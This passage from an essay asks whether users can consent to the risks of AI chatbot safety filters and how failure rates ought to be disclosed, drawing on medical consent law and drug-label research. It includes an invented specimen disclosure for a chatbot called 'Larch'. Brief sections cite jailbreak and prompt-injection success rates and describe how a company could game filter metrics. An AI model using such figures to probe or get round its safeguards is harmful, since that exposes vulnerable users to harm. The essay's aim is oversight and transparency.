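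Children generally need someone to consent for them. The D.C. Circuit explains that, except in an emergency, a doctor must get a relative's permission to treat a child, though some American states let mature minors decide for themselves in limited cases. Canterbury was legally still a minor at 19, and the court saw no reason why Spence couldn't have told his mother about the risk of paralysis. For an operation, a parent can ask questions, weigh one decision and stay nearby. A parent who approves a chatbot account is agreeing to thousands of private conversations over several years. That permission means much more if the parent knows that the filter weakens in long conversations and has some way to limit them. Even then, it doesn't excuse carelessness by the company, just as a parent's consent to surgery doesn't excuse carelessness by the surgeon.

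People in a severe crisis may be unable to weigh a risk. Medical law lets doctors treat an unconscious patient without consent if waiting would be more dangerous than treatment. This exception exists to get the patient help, and the patient hasn't agreed to accept harm from bad treatment. A company that knows some of its users are in crisis can likewise conclude that those users need better protection, because they can't be expected to protect themselves.

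Doctors may withhold information that would seriously harm a patient. A chatbot company could have good reason not to tell a suicidal person how often its filter fails, but it couldn't then claim that the person had accepted the risk.

People can plan for a crisis while they are well. Patients sign advance directives to tell doctors how to treat them if they lose the capacity to decide. A chatbot could let users choose a stricter filter in advance, or name a friend for it to contact, and make those settings hard to reverse in the middle of the night. This would give weight to the judgement users made while they were able to consent.

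Employees and pupils usually understand the risk well enough, but they may not be free to refuse it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a doctor who invites her own patients to join her study. If a patient fears that refusing would lead to worse care, many people consider the consent involuntary, even if the doctor never made a threat. An employee whose manager has bought an AI agent for the whole office and a pupil who must use a chatbot to finish an assignment are in a similar position.

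An employer can consent to risks that fall on the business, such as a leaked client list, but not to risks to an employee's health. A school that wants genuine agreement from families could offer an equally good way to do the assignment without the chatbot. Philosophers make the same point about drug trials, where patients' decision to join is more voluntary if they will get the medicine either way.

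### People who never used the product

A person who consents permits someone else to do something to them. A user can therefore accept a risk to their own health, money or reputation, but can't accept on behalf of students at Florida State University the risk that those students will be shot. Better disclosure to users can't change this. Publishing the failure rate in every newspaper wouldn't either, because readers would have no way to opt out of the risk.

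The company doesn't necessarily wrong people by exposing them to a risk they haven't consented to. Hayenhjelm and Wolff (2012), in *The Moral Problem of Risk Impositions*, point out that almost everything people do imposes some risk on others. If everyone had a right not to face any risk without consenting, nobody could drive to work or light a stove, which they call the problem of paralysis.

*Risk Ethics*, an encyclopedia article, explains the difficulty with the utilitarian alternative, which allows any risk whose total benefits exceed its total harms. This approach lets a large gain to one person justify a loss to another, and treats endangering a stranger for profit no differently from endangering oneself. A company could then use the billions it makes from satisfied users to offset the deaths of a few people who got nothing.

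*A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* examines two ways to recognize a right against risk without prohibiting ordinary activities. The right could apply only to risks above a certain threshold, or people could be allowed to impose risks as long as they compensate anyone they harm. The paper finds serious practical problems with both and concludes that the right is probably untenable without a good account of where to set the threshold. Medical law avoids this difficulty by using what matters to the particular patient as the standard, but a company can't adjust its biology filter to suit each of the millions of people it might endanger.

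It also matters whether we judge a risk before or after we know who has suffered. Suppose a filter's failures give each of 300 million people a 1 in 100 million chance of dying this year. Beforehand, each person has only a tiny complaint, and may well benefit from AI by more than enough to outweigh it. Afterwards, about three people will have died, and their families are unlikely to accept that the risk was small. Contractualists, who think an action must be justifiable to each person it affects, disagree about which view to take. *The Luckless and the Doomed* (2018) defends judging afterwards as a reasonable option, but acknowledges that it seems to forbid many valuable activities. For example, few bridges could be built if each had to be justifiable to any worker who fell during construction.

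The same individual risk could come from a 1 in 100 million chance that everyone dies together. The expected number of deaths is still three, but most people would consider this far worse, and a per-person failure rate doesn't show the difference.

Imposing a filter's remaining risk on strangers could be fairer if they share in the AI's benefits, as pedestrians benefit from ambulances and delivery vans even if they never drive. Strangers might benefit from AI if it produces medicines that everyone can use, but a loosely filtered companion app offers very little to people who don't use it.

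The company could also pay for the harm. Endörfer argues that compensation is likely to be immensely important in reaching a compromise that lets very beneficial but risky activities continue. If that is right, a disclosure to users shouldn't reduce what the company owes to strangers, because the promise to pay them was part of what made the risk acceptable. But money can't compensate the dead, and no company could pay for all the harm a pandemic causes.

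Finally, a public authority could decide how much risk is acceptable. Governments change traffic rules that affect how many people die on the roads, and nobody expects them to get each citizen's consent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar suggestion about research on anonymous health records. The main danger there is a data breach, and few patients could judge how likely one is, so technical and legal safeguards, with democratic decisions about any remaining risk, may protect people better than consent forms. The same seems true of biology filters. A regulator can order a company to improve its filter, and the public can vote out a government that lets too many dangerous requests through. This isn't individual consent, and people who lose the vote still bear the risk, but they have some say in it.

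### Does an ordinary product need consent?

People don't give informed consent when they buy household products such as kettles. If every seller had to explain every risk and check that the buyer had understood, shops would close, and ten minutes on each of 200 products would take a buyer more than 33 hours. Many people also don't want the explanation. Schneider (1998), whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites among the critics of informed consent, emphasises that many patients would rather leave certain decisions to their doctors.

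The UK Supreme Court considered some of these complaints in *Montgomery*, including that doctors don't have time to discuss every risk. It answered that the law has to make even hurried doctors stop and talk to their patients. That answer suits an operation that might disable a child, but it would be excessive for a chatbot that suggests recipes. Medicine makes this distinction too, and a nurse taking blood doesn't have to explain the dangers of a clean needle at length to each patient.

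According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Manson and O'Neill (2007) hold that consent mainly protects people against deceit and coercion. They argue that patients need easy access to information in case they suspect abuse, whether or not they ever read it. On this account, a system card can be valuable even if hardly any users open it, because journalists and lawyers can use it to check whether the company has lied. This gives the company a reason to publish the failure rate, but no reason to say that its users accepted it.

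Full consent seems to matter more when the danger is greater, the decision is more personal, and the party asking for consent has stronger conflicts of interest and less oversight. All of these conditions apply strongly to a chatbot that acts as a companion to lonely people, since its maker profits from long conversations and few outsiders can see them. The company should probably get from adults something close to the consent a doctor gets from a patient, and shouldn't rely on consent at all for children or people in crisis.

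The critics are right that demanding informed consent would be absurd for most other uses. People can buy a kettle without studying its failure rate because they expect the manufacturer to make it reasonably safe and to pay if a defect burns them. An AI company that wants its chatbot treated the same way can't also claim that anyone it harmed had agreed to the risk.

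## What a useful failure-rate disclosure would contain

A published failure rate can help a parent set limits or a business choose a supplier, but it can't make a filter's users willing risk-takers. How much it helps depends on how the company presents the rate. The most relevant experience comes from medicine, where researchers have tested several ways of telling the public how often a treatment fails or does harm.

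### The drug facts box

American drug advertisements must mention side effects, but few give any figures for how well the drug works. One advertisement for Lipitor, a cholesterol drug, said that it cut the risk of stroke by "nearly half". The risk over four years fell from 2.8% to 1.5%, according to *The Drug Facts Box* (Schwartz and Woloshin, 2013). The US Food and Drug Administration publishes reviews that contain such data, but they typically run to hundreds of pages and are badly organised. AI system cards have a similar problem.

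The drug facts box is a one-page table that shows how often each good or bad outcome happens with and without the drug. The box for Abilify, which some patients take alongside an antidepressant, shows that an extra 11% of patients improved substantially and an extra 21% developed severe restlessness, compared with patients on a placebo.

Schwartz and Woloshin tested the box with their colleague Gilbert Welch in two randomised trials published in 2009. Participants were between 35 and 70 years old and answered by post, according to the health website The Doctor Will See You Now. Everyone saw advertisements for two drugs. One group also got the usual fine print, and the other got a facts box for each drug instead.

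In the first trial, 231 people compared two heartburn drugs, one of which was clearly better. Of those who saw the boxes, 68% chose the better drug, compared with 31% of those who saw the fine print. Wiencke's *Drug info boxes contain "just the facts, ma'am"* adds that 70% of the box group recognised that this drug was "a lot more effective", compared with 8% of the fine-print group. In the second trial, 72% of the box group correctly identified how much one drug reduced the risk of heart attacks, compared with 9% of the fine-print group. In the fine-print group, 65% overestimated the benefit at least tenfold.

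These effects are much larger than those of most warnings, but the comparison favored the box because its readers had the answers in front of them, while the other group had to guess how well the drugs worked. The participants also knew that someone would ask them questions, and the choice had no consequences for their health. Schwartz and Woloshin invented the box and later co-founded a company in the field, so they had an interest in the box's success. The trials are good evidence that most people can use a clear table once they are reading it, but not that people would look for one.

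In a later trial with 2,944 people, 53% of those who read a brief explanation about the safety of new drugs chose an older drug over an equally effective new one, compared with 34% of those who didn't read it. An AI company could similarly write about a newly released filter, "We have used this filter for only three weeks, so we may not know all its weaknesses."

### Words, counts and percentages

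If a company says that its filter "rarely" fails, it could frighten users more than the true rate would, and it commits itself to nothing that anyone could check. European guidelines from 1998 suggested that drug leaflets call a side effect "common" if it affects between 1% and 10% of patients, and "rare" if it affects between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000. In *Words or numbers?*, Büchter, Fechtelpeter and colleagues (2014) combined ten trials that compared these words with figures. People who read "common" put the risk about 35 percentage points higher than people who saw a number, and for "rare" the gap was about 10 points.

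Giving people numbers didn't completely solve the problem. In the trials that reported accuracy, only 9% to 50% of the people who had seen a number gave the correct one when asked how likely the side effect was.

Researchers disagree about which kind of number works best. *The Effect of Alternative Summary Statistics for Communicating Risk Reduction* (Carling, Kristoffersen and colleagues, 2009) favoured counts such as "3 in 1,000". Schwartz and Woloshin found that percentages alone worked as well as percentages with counts, and sometimes better. A pilot trial with 227 people, *Efficacy of Three Numerical Presentation Formats on Lay People's Comprehension* (Aubertin, Frese and colleagues, 2023), found almost no difference between counts, percentages and bar charts. The systematic review *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 1* (Ancker, Benda and colleagues,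 2025) found conflicting results. Counts may well be a good choice, but this evidence doesn't show that they are better than percentages.

There is more agreement about what to avoid. *Evidence on Methods for Communicating Health-Related Probabilities* (Zikmund-Fisher, Benda and Ancker, 2025) found strong evidence against the "1 in X" format, which makes risks seem larger, and in favour of using the same denominator throughout. Readers can see at once that 40 in 1,000 is worse than 4 in 1,000, but they have to stop and think to compare 1 in 25 with 1 in 250.

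Companies can also influence how large a risk seems by choosing the format. *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19* reports that percentages made a risk seem lowest, "x out of 1,000" made it seem higher, and "1 in x" made it seem highest. A company that picks its own format will be tempted to use the percentage, and its critics will be tempted to use "1 in x". A common format would stop both from choosing the one that suits them.

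Whichever format a company uses, readers need to know what the number is a share of. Bonner, Trevena and colleagues, in *Current Best Practice for Presenting Probabilities in Patient Decision Aids*, give the example of a doctor who tells a patient that an antidepressant carries a "30–50% chance" of sexual problems. The doctor means that 30% to 50% of patients have them, but the patient may think she will have problems in a third of her own sexual encounters. Readers could just as easily misread "Our filter fails 2% of the time."

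### Perfect use and typical use

Contraceptives have two failure rates. The perfect-use rate is how often people become pregnant when they follow the instructions every time, and the typical-use rate also includes people who forget a pill or skip a condom. The table gives the approximate number of pregnancies per 100 people who use each method for a year.

| Method | Perfect use | Typical use | Source |
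|---|---|---|---|
| Pill | 0.3 | 7 | Sanders and colleagues |
| Condom | 2 | 13 | Sanders and colleagues |
| Natural Cycles app | 1.8 | 6.5 | FDA |
| A second fertility app | 0.8 | 5.2 | Innolitics |

*Three-Year Contraceptive Failure Rates During the HER Salt Lake Contraceptive Initiative* (Sanders, Carter and colleagues, 2026) gives the pill and condom figures. Natural Cycles is a phone app that uses a woman's temperature and menstrual cycle to predict which days she could become pregnant. The FDA (2018) published both rates from studies of 15,570 women, and explained what each meant, when it allowed the company to market the app as a contraceptive. A woman who reads this learns that she can avoid most of the risk by abstaining or using protection whenever the app tells her to.

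Natural Cycles, a birth control app, seems to be the closest existing model for disclosing a safety filter's failure rate. It is software that ordinary people use without supervision, and it sometimes fails. It fails much less often when used carefully (perfect use) than in normal life (typical use). A filter's failure rate on single test messages resembles a perfect-use rate, and its rate in long, messy conversations resembles a typical-use rate.

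Britain's Advertising Standards Authority (ASA) has already ruled against a company that based its advertising on the better figure. It found Natural Cycles' claim to be a "highly accurate contraceptive app" misleading because the claim relied on perfect use. Only 9.7% of users' cycles in the studies the ASA reviewed met that standard, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *'Misleading' ad for contraceptive app banned by advertising watchdog*. By the same reasoning, a chatbot company shouldn't lead with its single-message rate if the users most at risk tend to talk for hours.

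Typical use also varies with who the users are and how much help they get. Sanders and colleagues followed people in Utah who received counselling, same-day contraception and free refills. In the first year, 1.9 of every 100 pill users became pregnant, compared with the usual 7. The participants had said they wanted to avoid pregnancy and were not randomly assigned to the programme, so free refills may not explain the whole difference. Still, the result suggests that a provider can reduce typical-use failures by making the same pill easier to take. A chatbot company might similarly reduce failures by switching on a time limit for teenagers by default.

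The comparison with a contraceptive app fails in two ways. Someone in a suicidal crisis can't decide to become a calm user the way a woman who has been careless with the app can decide to be careful. Some people also try to defeat a filter, which nobody does with a contraceptive app, so a filter needs a separate failure rate for determined attacks.

### A specimen disclosure

Suppose a company runs a chatbot called Larch, which has 38 million conversations a month. The company's detector finds signs of suicidal thinking in 60,000 of them. The user sends one message in 20,000 of these, between 2 and 50 in 30,000, and more than 50 in 10,000.

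An outside auditor reads a random sample of conversations from each group, with at most one per user. The auditor counts a conversation as a failure if any reply encourages suicide or self-harm or explains how to do it. Separately, skilled testers choose 200 forbidden tasks and try up to 20 times on each to get past the filter. All the figures in the table are invented.

| Situation | Checked | Failures | Failures per 1,000 | 95% range |
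|---|---|---|---|---|
| One message | 4,000 | 12 | 3 | 2 to 5 |
| 2 to 50 messages | 2,000 | 20 | 10 | 6 to 15 |
| More than 50 messages | 1,000 | 40 | 40 | 30 to 54 |
| More than 50 messages, user under 18 (separate sample) | 400 | 24 | 60 | 41 to 88 |
| Determined attack, up to 20 tries per task | 200 | 36 | 180 | 133 to 239 |

The company can now estimate how many of the 60,000 conversations go wrong each month:

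(20,000 × 0.003) + (30,000 × 0.01) + (10,000 × 0.04) = 60 + 300 + 400 = 760.

The longest conversations make up a sixth of the 60,000 but more than half of the failures. Parents can use this information, and the company can use it to decide where to work first.

The failure rate for teenagers is higher than the rate for all users in long conversations, but the two ranges overlap, and a gap of this size could easily be due to chance. The company should say that the filter may work less well for teenagers, and it should arrange a larger sample.

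The 95% ranges account only for sampling error. They leave out dangerous conversations that the detector missed. The auditor could find some of these by setting the detector to flag many more conversations and reviewing them by hand. Even then, the company should state plainly that its figures leave out an unknown number of cases.

The next table compares a full disclosure of these results with a misleading one. A careful lawyer could defend almost every line of the misleading version, in the right-hand column.

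| Subject | Useful version | Misleading version |
|---|---|---|
| The harm | A reply that encourages suicide or self-harm, or explains how to do it | A "critical safety incident" |
| The denominator | Conversations in which we detected signs of suicidal thinking | All conversations |
| Ordinary use | The filter fails in about 13 of every 1,000 such conversations, or 760 a month | 99.998% of conversations are free of critical safety incidents |
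| Length | 3 in 1,000 after one message; 40 in 1,000 after more than 50 | Failure rates as low as 0.3% |
| Determined attack | Skilled testers succeeded at 180 of every 1,000 tasks within 20 tries | Blocks 99% of attacks |
| Higher-risk groups | About 60 in 1,000 for under-18s in the longest conversations; we are checking this with a larger sample | Designed with teenagers in mind |
| Uncertainty | See the ranges; we also can't count conversations our detector missed | Rigorously tested |
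| Version and date | Larch 4.2, September 2026; we changed the filter on 3 November and are retesting it | Our most advanced safeguards yet |
| Who measured it | An auditor we paid, which chose the conversations and graded them | Independently verified |
| What you can do | Set a time limit; in a crisis, call the number on the screen | Please use Larch responsibly |
| What we are doing | From March, a trained counsellor will be able to join long conversations about suicide; our target is 10 failures in 1,000 | We are always improving |
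| Who bears the loss | Reading this doesn't waive any claim against us | You use Larch at your own risk, to the extent the law allows |

The 99.998% figure counts 760 failures against all 38 million conversations, most of which are about topics such as recipes and homework. The 0.3% is the rate for single messages, and "as low as" gives no upper limit.

The company calculated the 99% by counting attempts instead of tasks. The testers made about 3,600 attempts, and 36 worked, so the filter stopped 99% of attempts. But a patient attacker with one of these tasks in mind still had an 18% chance of succeeding.

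The vaguer lines mislead in less obvious ways. "Independently verified" could mean that an auditor picked the conversations and read every one, or that an accountant checked the company's arithmetic. "Our most advanced safeguards yet" obscures the fact that the company measured one filter and now runs a different one.

Like the others, the last line changes how safe people feel, but it also changes what an injured person thinks they are entitled to. A family that reads "at your own risk" may never call a lawyer, even if a court would ignore the phrase.

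### Different versions for different readers

Few people will read twelve lines about a chatbot before using it. Schwartz and Woloshin planned two versions of their box, a short one for patients and a longer one for doctors with data from every major trial submitted to the FDA. An AI company needs at least three versions of its disclosure.

The disclosure could appear when a parent is setting up a teenager's account and has time to make a decision. The screen could read: "Larch's protections against self-harm work less well in long conversations. When a user shows signs of suicidal thinking, the protections fail in about 40 of every 1,000 conversations with more than 50 messages, compared with 3 of every 1,000 conversations with only one message." A switch for a daily time limit should be directly underneath, on by default.

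Someone who has been talking to Larch about suicide for two hours needs an instruction, not a failure rate. The notice could read, "This has been a long conversation, and Larch's safety protections work less well in long conversations. Please stop here and talk to a person." A button below it would call a crisis line. This wording might still make a lonely person feel dismissed, so the company should test it with clinicians before relying on it.

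Businesses need the full tables of test results. Samadi argues that a public safety claim should show what the company tested, what it compared the result with, whether the safeguards were on, what the attackers could do and what remains uncertain. Browser attacks on Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded 31.5% of the time without safeguards and 0.5% of the time with them. But VentureBeat notes that the 0.5% applies to Anthropic's own browser products, and customers who build on its API don't get those safeguards. If those customers relied on the 0.5% figure, they could underestimate their risk by a factor of about 60.

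A busy buyer can also miss a change because of how a score is presented. OpenAI's robustness score for one kind of prompt injection fell from 0.998 for an earlier model to 0.963 for GPT-5.5. If the score is the share of attacks the model resists, the share that succeed rose from 0.2% to 3.7%, an eighteenfold increase. A table for businesses should show the failure rate itself, next to the previous version's rate.

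Regulators should get everything that businesses get, plus the material that is too sensitive to publish, including the attacks that worked, the graders' instructions and a record of every change to the filter. They also need the rate of wrongful blocking, because a company could make its failure rate look better by blocking more harmless requests.

### An app that has to publish its failure rate

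American law already requires much of this for contraceptive apps. After approving one of them, Natural Cycles, the FDA set rules for them all in *Classification of the Software Application for Contraception* (2019). The company must show in clinical tests that the app works for its intended users. The label must state that no contraceptive is 100% effective, name anything that could make the app less accurate, summarise the study results, and compare the app with other forms of contraception. These requirements were still in the federal code in January 2025, according to FindLaw's *Software application for contraception*.

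The FDA also requires the company to test whether people can tell if the app is suitable for them and use it correctly, using only the instructions. A similar rule would be especially valuable for chatbots. The company would have to show its notice to a few hundred parents and check that they understood when the filter is weakest. If most of them thought that it fails in 0.3% of long conversations, the company would have to rewrite the notice, even if it was accurate.

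The FDA's rule works partly because everyone agrees on what a contraceptive failure is. A pregnancy test can confirm one, while two psychiatrists may disagree about whether a chatbot's reply was harmful. A regulator would have to define failure for each kind of harm and revise the definitions as problems emerged. The contraceptive rule is also a condition of selling a medical device. A general-purpose chatbot doesn't need the FDA's permission to answer questions, so lawmakers would probably have to create a duty to disclose its failure rate. The Texas settlement with Pieces Technologies required the company to define its error rates or have them audited, but it binds only that company.

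### Who could check the figures

Drug labels show why it isn't enough for a regulator to approve what a company has written. Drug companies write the labels, and the FDA reviews them. The label for Zometa, a drug that some cancer patients take, warned that a dose of 8 milligrams could damage the kidneys but omitted that 33% of trial patients on that dose had died, compared with 19% on the approved dose. Schwartz and Woloshin therefore took the figures for their boxes mainly from reviews by the FDA's scientists.

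Outside testers can attack a public chatbot without anyone's permission, which is a good way to check the last row of Larch's table. Checking the other rows requires access to real conversations. Reading strangers' conversations about suicide is a serious intrusion, so the auditor should see them only on the company's systems, with names and other identifying details removed. The auditor also has to choose the sample, because if the company chooses it, the auditor can confirm only that the company counted correctly.

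In late 2026 the two largest American developers began letting outside evaluators work inside their companies. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access much like an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and weaker rights to publish. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. These groups publish independently, but each works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

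These arrangements could solve the problem of access, but their limits matter more for a failure rate than for most research. An evaluator whose agreed scope covers only whether a model might sabotage its developer won't count harmful replies to teenagers. A three-month delay may be harmless for a paper on how models reason, but a company may replace its filter in that time. A company can reasonably redact a working attack, but not the denominator, the number of tries or whether the safeguards were on, because readers need these to interpret the rate. The agreements could specify that the company may never remove those items.

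An auditor who wants next year's contract also has a financial reason to be lenient. A regulator could choose the auditor and bill the company. That would cost the company about the same and make a lenient auditor less likely to be hired.

### Objections to publishing

The objection that disclosure helps attackers is partly right. Someone who reads that skilled testers succeeded at 18% of tasks on Larch, and at 2% on a competitor, will try Larch first. But experienced attackers can learn this fairly quickly by trying both, and they can't work out from the number which words to type. The company should publish the rate and withhold the methods. For the most dangerous subjects, such as biological weapons, there is a good case for giving the detailed rates only to regulators and vetted customers until the company has fixed the weakness.

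Others worry about false precision. A rate of "1.267%" makes the company seem to know far more than it does, and Ancker and colleagues cite a large study in which people remembered a percentage less well with each added decimal place. "About 13 in 1,000" is better on both counts. Showing the uncertainty is harder, because readers may find ranges upsetting and hard to understand, as Bonner and colleagues warn. A sensible compromise is to give users a rounded figure and put the ranges in the tables for businesses and regulators. But companies should also tell users about any uncertainty large enough to change a decision. The second fertility app in the earlier table had a typical-use rate of 5.2, with a range of 3.4 to 7.7, and a worst-case estimate of 12, according to Innolitics, which summarises FDA decisions. A couple willing to accept a 5% risk might decide against the app if they knew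 the risk could be 12%.

Filters change so often that a figure may be out of date within weeks. Larch's disclosure has this problem, since the company measured the filter in September and changed it in November. A small check can still catch a serious decline. An auditor would need to read about 550 of the longest conversations from each version to have an 80% chance of noticing that failures had doubled from 40 to 80 in 1,000. Larch has that many in two days. Noticing a rise from 3 to 6 in 1,000 among single messages would take about 7,800 from each version, which is probably too many to read after every small update. The company could run the small check after each change and the full audit twice a year, and mark the old figures as out of date in the meantime.

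Companies may also improve the number without improving the filter. Samadi notes that NIST, the US standards agency, warns that people can game measures of AI risk. Gaming is harder when the auditor samples real conversations instead of using a fixed list of prompts, but it is still possible. Suppose Larch's company ended every conversation at 50 messages and invited the user to start another. The worst row of the table would disappear, and a teenager's all-night conversation would be counted as four or five. To prevent this, the auditor could count everything a user writes in a day as one conversation. Whoever sets the rules will have to keep looking for such tricks and change the measure when one appears.

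Finally, most users will ignore the disclosure. Insurers and the engineers who choose software for hospitals and schools can still use the full tables. Everyone else has to rely on the two short notices and on default settings that protect them even if they read nothing. For example, a time limit that is already on when a parent opens the account works even if the parent skips the screen.
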